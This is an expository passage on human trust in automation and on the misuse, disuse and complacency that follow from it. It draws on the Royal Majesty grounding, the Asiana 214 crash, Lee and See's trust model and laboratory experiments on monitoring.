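Some of what went wrong had other causes. The officers testified that they understood "SOL" and "DR" and had seen them before, but they read the ship's coordinates off the same small screen every hour without noticing the letters. Someone had also left the depth alarm at zero, the setting for use in harbour. At its usual setting of three metres, the alarm might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

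The second officer, who took over at 20:00, also had growing evidence that the ship was in the wrong place. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but he did not act on these reports. He also failed to find the next buoy but told the master he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked the buoy up. His faith in the GPS may explain why he did not worry about the missing buoy, but not why he reported seeing it. The master then relied on a colleague's false report as well as a faulty machine.

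Testimony about what people believed and did is imperfect evidence. The chief officer said he had compared the GPS with the Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. By the time of the grounding, the Loran-C was right and the GPS was off by at least 15 miles. The NTSB found no sign that the Loran-C had malfunctioned earlier, and concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two.

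### What the pilot of Asiana 214 expected

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 operated by Asiana Airlines struck a seawall at San Francisco airport. Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, and the instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time. Central to the accident was the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust to control the aircraft's speed.

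The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) describes how the aircraft was much too high when it was five nautical miles from the runway. To descend faster, the pilot selected an autopilot mode called flight level change, believing that it would reduce thrust and take the aircraft down. But this mode takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the crew has selected, and less than a minute earlier he had selected 3,000 feet in case he needed to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb.

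The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, believing that the autothrottle would then resume control of the speed. But overriding the autothrottle this way had put it into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them. Cox, an NTSB investigator, explains that Boeing added this mode so that pilots could adjust thrust temporarily without disconnecting the autothrottle.

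The pilot also believed that the autothrottle would engage by itself if the aircraft became too slow. It had a feature that did this, but not in HOLD, so he held a false belief about operating conditions. This belief and his belief that the autothrottle would take over again led him to a false belief about what the machine was doing at that moment.

The cockpit display showed the change to HOLD, but neither the two pilots nor the first officer observing from the seat behind them noticed. At 500 feet the speed was 137 knots, exactly right for the approach, but it was falling fast with the engines at idle. According to a presentation by the NTSB, the instructor called out "speed" at 90 feet, when the aircraft was down to 110 knots. He added power, but it was too late to climb away.

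*Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports how two of the investigators, Cox and William Bramble, explained why the crew took so long to notice the low speed. The instructor missed it for about 17 seconds and the pilot flying for at least 24. Bramble said that people look where they expect to find something, and the crew expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed. They were also tired and busy. The instructor was working through the landing checklist while the pilot flying, who had little practice at this kind of approach in a 777 and was afraid of failing his training flight, tried to correct the descent. The NTSB attributed the poor speed monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, so a false belief was one of several causes.

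An Asiana ground instructor said he had warned his students, including this pilot, about the exception. Other Asiana pilots also misunderstood the autothrottle. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which pilots estimated that about 42 per cent of their knowledge of automatic flight systems came from scheduled flights. Pilots who learn this way infer a system's rules from its behaviour in ordinary conditions, where the exceptions seldom appear.

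An informal habit among Asiana pilots may have made the autothrottle's rules harder to learn. On a visual approach, they commonly switched off both pilots' flight directors (displays that show which way to steer) and then turned one back on. With both off, the autothrottle would start controlling the speed again, so a pilot who did this might have restored the speed control without knowing that it had gone. On this flight, the two switches were never off together, so the speed control was not restored this way.

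### Mode errors

Both accidents involved a *mode error*, in which someone acts on a mistaken belief about which setting or state a machine is in. For example, a typist might enter a password without realizing that caps lock is on. The same action has different effects in different modes, so a person can do exactly what they intended and get the wrong result.

On 20 January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg when it descended too steeply and hit a mountain near Mont Sainte-Odile. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board. The A320's autopilot could follow either a descent angle or a vertical speed. Pilots entered both with the same knob, read both in the same window and switched between them by pressing a button. In angle mode "3.3" meant 3.3 degrees, while in vertical speed mode "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. The planned angle required a descent rate of 800 feet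 per minute, according to Adenot and Nehme's *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis*.

The usual account of the 1992 crash near Mont Sainte-Odile is that the crew believed they had selected an angle of descent when the autopilot was following a vertical speed. That is probable, but the pilots died, so nobody could ask them. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) did not settle on a single explanation. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's summary, *Airbus A320-111*, the investigation considered a misunderstanding about the vertical mode, or a mistake in entering the value, "quite probable" and a fault in the control unit "very improbable".

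Adenot and Nehme distinguish two ways in which the captain could have made the mistake. He might have forgotten to change the mode before dialling in 3.3, in which case he held a false belief about the mode. Or he might have meant to use vertical speed and dialled in 3.3 automatically because he had worked out that figure beforehand, in which case he knew the mode and his hand slipped into the wrong entry. The aircraft would have descended identically in either case, and the flight data cannot show what he was thinking.

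Mode errors become harder to avoid when a machine can change mode without a direct command, because an operator can remember every button they pressed and still be wrong about the machine's state. Caps lock stays off until somebody presses the key, but the Royal Majesty's receiver changed mode because a cable came loose, and the 777's autothrottle changed mode because the pilot moved the levers.

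### What airline pilots did not know

*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) collects studies of pilots using the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along a programmed route. A pilot's misunderstanding of the system usually comes to light only if it contributes to an accident, so Sarter and Woods looked for misunderstandings before they did any harm. They first gathered pilots' accounts of problems in normal service and observed pilots learning to use the system. Then they put 20 airline pilots through a simulated flight with situations designed to reveal gaps in their knowledge.

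The pilots handled routine tasks well, but in less common situations they had trouble keeping track of what the system was doing, and many did not fully understand how its modes worked together. In one test, they had to abandon a take-off at 40 knots, while the autothrottle was still controlling the engines. They needed to pull the levers back and disconnect the autothrottle, or it would push the levers forward again. Most of the pilots did not disconnect it.

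Some pilots could explain a feature correctly when asked but did not use that knowledge in flight. This makes false beliefs hard to count. A pilot who passes a written test on the autothrottle and then forgets to disconnect it makes the same mistake as someone with a false belief, without holding one in the ordinary sense. The Asiana pilot, who had reportedly heard about the exception in class, may have been one such pilot.

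The simulation shows that professionals can still have gaps in their knowledge after training and months or years of service. Sarter and Woods attributed part of the problem to displays that gave pilots too little information about what the system was doing and would do next. The simulation does not measure how often pilots make such mistakes on ordinary flights, because Sarter and Woods chose situations in which they expected difficulty.

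### Reasonable beliefs and bad displays

If the displays were that poor, perhaps it is unfair to blame the accidents on anyone's beliefs. Asiana made a similar argument. According to KQED, the airline accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed but said the pilots reasonably believed the autothrottle would maintain it. The aviation news outlet AIN (2014) reported that Asiana also faulted the low-speed warning, which came too late for a recovery close to landing.

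The A320 Commission of Investigation similarly found that the symbols on the main flight display did not give pilots the best chance of noticing that they had confused the two modes. It recommended showing the selected vertical speed or angle on that display and using unambiguous units on the control unit.

The argument for blaming the design is strongest in the case of the Royal Majesty. The GPS receiver had a connection for a loud external alarm, but the installer left it unused. The two manufacturers had also made conflicting assumptions about each other's equipment. Raytheon built the receiver to identify itself as a GPS device even during dead reckoning, but to mark its data as invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, did not program it to check for that mark. Its designers expected a GPS device that had lost its signal to send blank data or a position that did not change. The officers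 were therefore relying on an autopilot designed around a false belief about the receiver.

Boeing rejected the criticism of the 777. AIN reported that the company pointed to "numerous cues" that should have alerted the crew. According to Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214*, Boeing also said that the automatic flight system had completed more than 55 million safe landings across several models. Those landings show that the design rarely leads to a crash, but they are weak evidence that pilots understand it. A false belief about HOLD does no harm on a flight where the autothrottle never enters that mode at a low speed.

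The NTSB attributed both accidents partly to the crew and partly to the design. It listed the Asiana pilot's accidental deactivation of speed control as part of the probable cause, and the system's complexity and poor documentation as contributing factors. For the Royal Majesty, it included over-reliance, inadequate training and deficient design in the probable cause. This is sensible, because bad design often causes misuse by giving people false beliefs. Either a continuous alarm or an officer who knew that the GPS had lost its satellites would probably have prevented the grounding, so one cannot divide the blame by asking whether the design or the crew was the real cause.

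The objection does matter for choosing a remedy. If a display misleads competent people, redesigning it may be easier than teaching every user about its exceptions. The NTSB asked for better training on the 777's autothrottle, but it also said a simpler design could help reduce this type of error.

But a reasonable belief does not always justify skipping a check. Suppose that comparing the GPS with the Loran-C cost $5 of an officer's time and would have revealed any serious fault. Suppose also that one unnoticed fault in ten led to a $7 million grounding, an average loss of $700,000 per unnoticed fault. By the cost rule, the comparison was worth making unless the chance of finding a fault was below 5 ÷ 700,000, or 1 in 140,000. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance was that low, the officers would have needed about 420,000 checks without a fault, which would have taken 48 years at one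 an hour.

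## How belief turns into reliance

A false belief about a machine leads to misuse only if it affects what someone does. A worker at a parcel depot might overrate the machine that reads addresses and still sort by hand because she enjoys it. Lee and See designed their model to explain how a belief leads to an act, and how the act then changes the belief.

### A loop from belief to reliance and back

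The model includes how risky it seems to rely on the machine, as well as trust, workload and self-confidence. The depot worker may trust the machine but still sort urgent medicines by hand.

Once the machine is running, the worker sees some of what it does and revises her belief, which makes the sequence a loop. This revision often goes wrong. If the machine sends a parcel to the wrong town, the mistake shows up there, where the worker doesn't see it, so her trust grows. Lee and See add that people may watch a machine less as they trust it more, so their trust can keep growing even if the machine occasionally fails. A worker who distrusts the machine and sorts by hand never sees it succeed, so her distrust lasts.

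How much people can learn about a machine without relying on it depends on what it does. If a device marks possible targets on a screen, users can compare its marks with what they see. But users can't judge an automatic pump controller until they let it run the pump.

The loop can turn a small difference in confidence into a large one. Suppose two people start at the depot on the same day, one slightly more confident in the machine than in herself and the other slightly less. The first switches it on, sees it work and comes to trust it, while the second never tries it. A year later they have opposite opinions of the same machine. Lee and See think this may be why people differ so much in their trust in automation. It also makes surveys hard to interpret, because heavy users who think highly of a machine may have held that opinion before they started using it or formed it through use.

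### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust fits a machine. *Calibration* is the overall match between trust and capability. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. *Specificity* is how closely trust follows the machine's separate functions and changes over time.

A person can be well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution. Suppose the depot has three machines that each handle the same number of parcels.

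| Machine | Labels it reads correctly | Labels the worker expects it to read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Newest | 99% | 84% |
| Middle | 90% | 83% |
| Oldest | 60% | 82% |

Both columns average 83 per cent, and the worker ranks the machines correctly. But she expects them to differ by at most two percentage points, when they actually differ by up to 39.

Suppose that checking a label costs £1 in time and catches every error, while a misdirected parcel costs £5 to retrieve. Checking then saves money when a machine misreads more than 20 per cent of labels. The worker expects error rates of 16 to 18 per cent, so she checks nothing. The oldest machine misreads 40 per cent, so she loses an average of £2 on each of its parcels, when checking would have cost £1. A researcher who asked only about the machines as a group would miss her mistake, because her belief about the group is accurate.

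Trust can also be slow to follow a change in the machine, which Lee and See call low *temporal specificity*. Lee and Moray, whose experiments supplied much of the evidence for the model, found that a first-order differential equation described how trust changed over time. In its simplest form, this is

*dT/dt = (C − T) ÷ τ*

where *T* is the person's trust, *C* is the trust that the machine's current performance deserves, and *τ* is a time constant. After a sudden change in the machine, the gap between *T* and *C* shrinks exponentially, falling to about 37 per cent of its original size after a time *τ*.

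Suppose a scratched lens cuts a machine's accuracy from 95 to 60 per cent. The worker hears about every misdirected parcel immediately, and her time constant is two days. After *t* days she expects an accuracy of 60 + 35*e*^(−*t*/2) per cent. Her estimate takes about 1.1 days to fall to 80 per cent, the level at which she starts checking. Until then she misuses the machine because her belief is out of date, even though she has all the evidence she needs.

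### Experiments in simulated factories

In Lee and Moray's experiments, published in 1992 and 1994, volunteers ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could switch each of the plant's three subsystems between automatic and manual control at any time. One subsystem failed from time to time under either kind of control. After each session, the volunteers rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in running the plant by hand.

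The difference between the two ratings mattered more than either one alone. People tended to choose automatic control when they trusted the automation more than themselves, and manual control when they trusted themselves more. Two operators who shared an accurate opinion of a controller could therefore use it differently if one overrated her own skill. Lee and See describe an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which the automation was modelled on people's own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, but the participants still had more confidence in themselves. In another study, errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' reliance on it more in a city they knew than in one they didn't.

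Faults in the pasteurisation plant lowered trust gradually, and trust recovered gradually, though not completely, once the faults stopped. Participants' behaviour changed much less than their trust. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that once participants had set a subsystem to automatic or manual control, they seldom switched it during that session, even after a failure. Some people tended to use manual control and others automatic.

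This stubbornness only seems to conflict with the best-known result of the experiments, a statistical model that accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in people's use of the automatic controllers. The model, which grew out of the doctoral research in Lee (1992), *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, included inertia and each person's general preference for one kind of control, as well as trust and self-confidence. Inertia means that if somebody leaves a controller on automatic all afternoon, the best predictor of their next choice is their previous one.

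In a 1996 study of a simulated milk plant, Muir and Moray found that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error. This is reasonable, because an operator can allow for a pump that always delivers 10 per cent too little more easily than for one that unpredictably delivers 2 per cent too much or too little. In both sets of experiments, a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar, independent controllers. Participants' trust was therefore quite specific, at least in a plant where they could see which part had failed.

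In the same study, operators began with faith in the automation, expecting it to cope with situations it had not yet been shown to handle. As they gained experience, the best predictor of their trust became dependability, a sense that they could rely on the machine as a whole, and finally predictability, meaning that the machine acts consistently.

Later experiments have not reproduced this order well. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the experiment with 12 students and later with a group of engineering students, and also ran a version in a driving simulator. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. These results weaken the often-cited claim that trust in a new machine begins as faith.

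*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) poses a more serious challenge to the model. In the study, 17 US Army aviators handled four simulated tasks at once, in four trials of about five minutes each. They could automate any of the tasks, and the automation was 70 per cent reliable in some trials and 90 per cent in others. Neither their general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in this system predicted how long they left the automation on. The system's reliability made no detectable difference either.

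The aviators' use of automation varied with the task. Out of 68 trials, they switched it on without prompting in 59 for managing resources and 51 for tracking a target, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring the aircraft's systems. When the software suggested switching it on, they were more likely to agree if their workload was high.

With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust, and five minutes is not long to learn whether a system is 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Ranes and colleagues also measured trust but not people's confidence in their own manual control, and the pasteurisation experiments suggest that reliance depends on how the two compare. Still, the results support the part of Lee and See's model that concerns workload and the task, and they are a reason to be wary of predicting reliance from a trust questionnaire.

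### Refusing the machine

The paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers were uneasy about losing familiar signs as well as about the controllers' accuracy. Shoshana Zuboff, who studied workplaces as they adopted computers, spoke to an operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable away from these signs. Other workers had gone by the smell. In terms of the model, the new arrangement had removed much of the evidence operators used to form their beliefs, and the operator may have been right to feel less well informed.

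Lee and See report that trust among the workers Zuboff studied grew first from trial and error, then from understanding how the technology worked, and finally from a leap of faith. Operators who had used computers before accepted the automation more readily.

Some people reject a machine for reasons other than its accuracy. *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) describes a bank that installed a system to do routine credit calculations for its analysts. Six months later, none of the 20 analysts had used it. One asked, "Why should I let it do my thinking for me?" The analysts felt that the system encroached on the part of their job that required thought.

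A data analyst in the same paper did the reverse and depended on a system she distrusted. She kept parallel records and often repeated its calculations by hand, so a report took her almost twice as long as it should have. Her checking might have been a sensible precaution or a waste of time, and the credit analysts might have been protecting their judgement or their pride. Zuboff gives no error rates for either system, so it is unclear whether these were cases of disuse. Both cases show that someone's opinion of a machine's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether they will use it.

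### Three causes of misuse

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* describes three kinds of error in choosing between automatic and manual control. In a *recognition error*, the operator does not realise that both options are available. In an *appraisal error*, the operator misjudges how useful one or both would be. In an *action error*, the operator knows which option is better but chooses the other.

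Any of these can lead to misuse at the depot. A new worker sends badly handwritten labels through the oldest machine because nobody has told her she may sort them by hand. Her colleague does the same because he thinks the oldest machine is as good as the newest. A third worker knows that the machine misreads four labels in ten and uses it anyway, because she would rather talk to her friends than sort parcels.

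Only the colleague has a false belief about how well the machine works. Even an appraisal error doesn't require such a belief, since somebody who knows the machine's error rate exactly but underrates her own sorting will still rely on it too much. The new worker lacks information about the depot's rules, and giving it to her would solve the problem. More information wouldn't help the third worker, who already knows everything relevant.

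Later research calls the third kind an *intent error*. People have an obvious motive for this kind of misuse when it saves effort, but it is harder to explain why they would knowingly do extra work to get a worse result. In *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) suspected that the reason was rivalry with the machine. They called this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. They predicted that the more people had personally invested in doing the task unaided, the less willing they would be to use automation.

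### The soldier experiments

In Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments with the camouflaged soldier, students who saw the computer aid's answer before giving their own had a .27 probability of making an error on slides where the aid was wrong, compared with .13 where it was right. The researchers interpreted this as a tendency towards misuse.

The result seemed to reverse in the betting studies, where students answered before seeing the aid's verdict and most then preferred their own record to that of a far better aid. In a study by Moes and colleagues, 67 per cent of students ignored the aid's decisions even after learning that, over 200 trials, it had made half as many errors as they had.

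A low opinion of machines would not explain this, because students in one study expected, before starting, that an automated aid would make about 14 errors on 200 slides and a human helper about 46. A high opinion would not explain it either, because people who think well of a machine should be willing to bet on it. If only beliefs about the aid's accuracy mattered, seeing its answers later should not have turned misuse into disuse.

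But the students may not have been over-relying on the aid even when they saw its answer first. If the average error rates of .27 when the aid was wrong and .13 when it was right applied to every group, students whose aid was right 90 per cent of the time would have made errors on about 14 per cent of the slides (0.9 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.27). Copying the aid would have reduced this to 10 per cent, so they would have done better to rely on it more. Students whose aid was right only 60 per cent of the time would have made errors on about 19 per cent, far fewer than the 40 per cent they would have made by copying it, so they were clearly judging the slides themselves as well. These figures are rough because the researchers estimated the error rates partly from the students' stated confidence.

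Other detection experiments also suggest that people make too little use of good advice while they are deciding. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 60, 85 or 96 per cent reliable. The two better aids improved performance and the worst did not. People gave the advice less weight than an ideal user would, but this mattered less with a less reliable aid, which an ideal user would also have given less weight. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, also examined a tendency towards disuse and found that people used diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. Poor resolution could produce this pattern if people's trust rises much less than the aid's reliability does.

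The apparent reversal is therefore weak evidence that the order of events switches people from misuse to disuse. The two arrangements in the soldier experiments also differed in more than the order. In one, the students judged a slide with the aid's help, and in the other they made a single bet on whose record was better. A person might sensibly take advice on a difficult slide and still want to be paid for their own work.

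The bets cost the students little, but they remain hard to explain by beliefs about the machine alone. The coupons were worth 50 cents for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides. If a student had made errors on 20 per cent of slides and the aid on 10 per cent, the student would have lost an average of 50 cents by betting on their own record. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that students did so partly to feel in control, and 50 cents is little to give up for that.

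The students gave different written reasons for their choices. Those who said they trusted the aid less than themselves may have made an appraisal error. In a group told that they and the aid had made about the same number of errors, 71 per cent said that choosing the aid would not earn them more. They were right, so their choice was not disuse. Others felt obliged to rely on themselves. One student thought it more "fair" to earn coupons by their own performance. Among students with an automated aid, 17 per cent gave reasons of this kind, compared with 44 per cent of those with a human helper. These students based their choice partly on what they deserved, and a more accurate estimate of the aid's error rate might not have changed it.

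Information did reduce disuse in a later experiment, in which Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce told students how much better the aid was doing than they were, after every slide, after all 200, or both. One would expect this if some of the students had been underrating the aid or overrating themselves.

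## Why people stop watching the machine

A person who hands a job to a machine often still has to watch the machine. Suppose a brewer bottles beer by hand while an automatic controller keeps the next batch at 20 degrees. The bottles need her attention every few seconds. The thermometer has shown 20 degrees all week, so she checks it less often. On Friday the cooling fails, and she doesn't notice for three hours.

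Human factors researchers call this *complacency*, which means checking an automated system less often than one should and therefore missing its failures. The brewer can be complacent in this sense without being smug. Her attention is limited, she also has the bottles to deal with, and the beer seems to be fine. Each time she looks and sees 20 degrees, looking again seems less worthwhile.

In 1983, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what makes this job awkward. As Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) retell her argument in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, companies bring in automatic control because it is cheaper or more reliable than a person, then ask a person to make sure it is working.

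### Three tasks at once

The standard experiment on complacency comes from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Participants used a simple flight simulation with three tasks. They did two by hand, keeping a marker on a target with a joystick and keeping the fuel tanks at the right level. A computer did the third, monitoring the engine gauges for malfunctions. It missed some, and the participants had to catch those.

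The computer caught about 88 per cent of the malfunctions throughout for some participants and only a little over half for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

Participants noticed 33 per cent of the computer's failures when its reliability was constant and 82 per cent when its reliability alternated. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Other participants, who had only the gauges to watch, caught nearly every failure whether or not the computer's reliability was constant.

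People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, so the failures were easy enough to see. Boredom is also an unlikely explanation, because these people had the dullest job and did best. The manual tasks cannot be the whole explanation either, since the participants with the alternating computer had the same joystick and fuel tanks.

Whether the computer performed steadily must also have mattered. Perhaps participants with a steady computer came to believe that they knew how it behaved and could safely leave it alone. Or perhaps a change in the computer's behaviour simply made people look at the gauges again. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

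People could overrate a computer that missed nearly half of the malfunctions because they learn about a failure only if they notice it or somebody tells them. Suppose the computer catches 55 malfunctions out of 100 and a participant notices a third of the other 45. The participant has then seen 55 successes and 15 failures, so the computer seems to catch 79 per cent. The same calculation gives 96 per cent for a computer that catches 88 out of 100. In both cases the participant ends up with a false belief, partly as a result of not watching. This is the loop in Lee and See's model, in which relying on a machine keeps people from seeing the evidence against it.

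### Rare failures and experienced people

Few real systems fail as often as the computer in the 1993 experiment. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore ran a similar test in 1996 in which the automation failed only once. About half of the participants who also had manual tasks noticed the failure, compared with nearly all of those who had only the gauges to watch. People were more likely to notice the failure if it came early in the session than if it came late. With one failure per person the percentages are rough, but the situation is closer to that of a ship's officer or a pilot, who may go years without a serious fault.

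Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that practice alone does not remove it. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes a test by Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automatic aid throughout a period when it was failing.

Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers in 2005, using a simulated radar display and an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. The aid helped when it was reliable. But when the aid missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to notice the conflict than when they had no aid. The researchers also tracked eye movements and found that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less often than those who caught it.

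Measuring how much controllers looked gives more direct evidence of reduced monitoring than counting the failures they missed. It doesn't show why some controllers looked less. They may have trusted the aid more or been busier with other aircraft.

Incident reports suggest that being busy with other tasks is a major reason people stop monitoring. Gawron writes that Jones and Endsley searched 143 incidents from a US aviation reporting system for cases in which people had lost track of what was going on. Failure to monitor was the largest problem, most often because another task distracted people. The researchers counted such distraction separately from over-reliance on automation. Gawron's example is the crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami in December 1972. The crew were trying to work out why a landing-gear light had not come on, and did not notice that the autopilot was no longer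 holding their altitude.

The two categories are hard to distinguish. A whole crew may focus on a faulty light because they believe the autopilot is controlling the aircraft safely. The reports are also voluntary, and the people who file them have reasons to write "I was distracted" rather than "I relied on the autopilot too much".

Taking the other tasks away may not be enough on a real flight. Schooler and Casner watched pilots in a cockpit and asked them from time to time what they were thinking about. UC Santa Barbara reports that interruptions, such as calls from air traffic control, caused pilots to miss important events. Pilots also missed events when nothing interrupted them, and they said they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight up to half of that time. Monitoring was near-perfect in the 1993 experiment, but those participants had a malfunction to look for every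 minute or so, while a pilot in cruise may have nothing to find for hours.

### Looking without seeing

In 1997, Duley and colleagues tested whether people miss failures because they seldom look at the gauges. They superimposed the engine gauges on the display for the joystick task, so that participants could see both at once. The participants still missed more failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied.

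People can therefore look at a display without taking in what it shows. The officers of the Royal Majesty had the same trouble with the letters "SOL" and "DR" on their GPS receiver. Eye tracking will not detect this kind of inattention, and requiring operators to look at a display every ten minutes may not prevent it.

The problem grows as the machine does more of the work. A controller might only sound an alarm when the beer gets warm, or it might also suggest what to do, or it might adjust the cooling itself. Onnasch, Wickens, Manzey and Li compared such arrangements in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier experiments. Slides published by the National Academies summarise their finding that with more automation, people looked less at the underlying process and understood less of what was going on, even while the automation was working well.

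Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. Automation that takes over more of a job helps more when it is right and does more damage when it is wrong. On this account, a designer who chooses how much to automate also determines how closely people will watch the machine, though the designer may not intend to.

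### How often a person should look

None of these experiments shows by itself that people checked the machine too rarely. Nobody can watch everything, and a machine that seldom fails needs checking less often than one that fails frequently. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection in 2000, arguing that one can call an operator complacent only after working out how often an ideal operator would have checked. Even an operator who checks that often will miss some failures, because a failure can happen between checks.

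The brewer's case shows how this works. It takes the cost rule for checking a single output and applies it to a process that runs all day. Let *c* be the cost of one look at the thermometer, *f* the average number of cooling failures per hour, and *s* the value of the beer that spoils in each hour of unnoticed failure. If the brewer looks every *T* hours, a failure goes unnoticed for *T ÷ 2* hours on average, so her average cost per hour is

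*c ÷ T + f × s × T ÷ 2*

This is lowest when

*T = √(2c ÷ (f × s))*

Suppose each check costs the brewer 10p in lost bottling, the cooling fails once in 100 hours on average, and an unnoticed failure spoils £20 of beer an hour. She should check once an hour. This minimizes the combined cost of checks and spoiled beer, at an average of 20p an hour. If the controller were four times as reliable, she should check every two hours, even though she would then take an hour on average to notice a failure instead of half an hour.

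Suppose a researcher visits the brewery and counts a failure as missed if the brewer does not notice it within ten minutes. The brewer looks once an hour, so she catches one failure in six. That is half the detection rate of the 1993 participants with the steady computer, but she could not catch more without losing money.

By this calculation, the brewer would be complacent if she looked only every four hours when the cooling fails once in 100 hours, because she would lose 42.5p an hour instead of 20p. She might do this because she believes the cooling fails once in 1,600 hours, which would make four hours the right interval. Or she might know the true rate and hate getting up, like the bookkeeper who found checking tedious.

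People adjust how often they check something based on how it behaves. In the 1960s John Senders had people monitor several dials at once, and they looked most often at the dials that moved fastest. Participants in complacency experiments may therefore have had good reason to neglect a task in which little happened.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to answer this by calculating the best pattern for checking the tasks in a flight simulation, one of which was automated. The best pattern in their model did not depend on how reliable the automation was, unlike in the brewery. They then applied the model to data from earlier research. Participants with highly reliable, constant automation monitored less efficiently than the others and fell short of the best pattern. But they became more efficient over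 time, and they should have become less efficient if growing complacency had caused their poor results.

This casts some doubt on the usual interpretation of the 1993 experiment, but the optimal pattern depends on how bad each kind of error is assumed to be. Participants in a laboratory lose nothing real when they miss a malfunction, so the researcher has to decide how many seconds of poor joystick control are as bad as one missed malfunction.

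Bahner, Hüper and Manzey avoided part of this difficulty in 2008. They gave 24 people a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and recorded which readings each person called up before accepting a diagnosis. They knew which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could count how many each person skipped. They found clear evidence of too little checking. But their standard was full verification, which treats skipping any of those readings as complacency, even when checking it would not be worth the effort.

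### A cause or a label

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel object, more fundamentally, that complacency does not explain anything. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), they call it a folk model, meaning a commonsense notion that passes for a scientific one. They argue that such a model replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove it wrong, and that people stretch it to cover situations it was never meant for.

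Examples of the relabelling are easy to find. The US aviation reporting system defines complacency partly as "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", so anyone who calls a crew complacent has already assumed that a false belief was to blame. Gawron cites another writer's view that the 1992 crash near Strasbourg shows what happens when pilots rely too much on automation. If the crew instead confused the autopilot's two descent modes, calling them complacent adds nothing to the explanation and may hide the role of the knob and display window that the two modes shared.

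Investigators outside aviation also often use the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency* describes a review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of incidents in which trains hit or nearly hit track workers. "Complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, but it was recorded in 75 per cent of cases, so it does little to distinguish one incident from another.

In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) repeats a circular exchange that John Flach wrote 20 years earlier. An investigator says that a pilot lost track of the situation because the pilot was complacent. When asked how anyone knows that, the investigator answers that the pilot lost track of the situation. Dekker adds that Moray and Inagaki showed complacency to be "nonsense". This overstates their argument, which sets a condition for using the term. They did object to the blame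 the word carries, and thought that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted by Aerossurance).

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics in 2008. They defended three concepts: trust in automation, mental workload, and situation awareness, which is a person's knowledge of what is going on around them. They argued that each is distinct from how well the person performs, and that researchers can measure it through behaviour, physical signs and people's own reports, and can build computer models that make predictions. Evidence could therefore show that a claim about trust or workload is false. They added that the critics, who had mocked their method for deciding what to automate as "abracadabra", had made factual errors about it.

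The reply is persuasive about workload and trust, but it does not list complacency among the concepts it defends, so the case for complacency as a concept has to rest on the experiments. The charge that no evidence could count against complacency seems wrong for those experiments, because the participants with the steady computer could have caught as many failures as the others, but they caught fewer. The charge of circularity is much stronger against accident reports, because an investigator has only one crew and one outcome to study, and usually no record of where anyone was looking.

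Dekker and Hollnagel propose studying what people do and putting less weight on states of mind that nobody can observe. A researcher could accept this and still use the word "complacency", as long as it means only that someone makes too few checks, whatever the reason.

Gemma Innes-Jones, a consultant whose work Aerossurance discusses, would drop the word "complacency" and ask instead whether the person saw the risk and, if so, why they accepted it. In one of the rail incidents, near Doncaster in 2015, a team walked back along a line that was still open to trains. They had done so earlier that day without trouble and assumed it would be all right again. The whole team agreed they had been complacent, but a trainer or manager can learn far more from knowing what they assumed.

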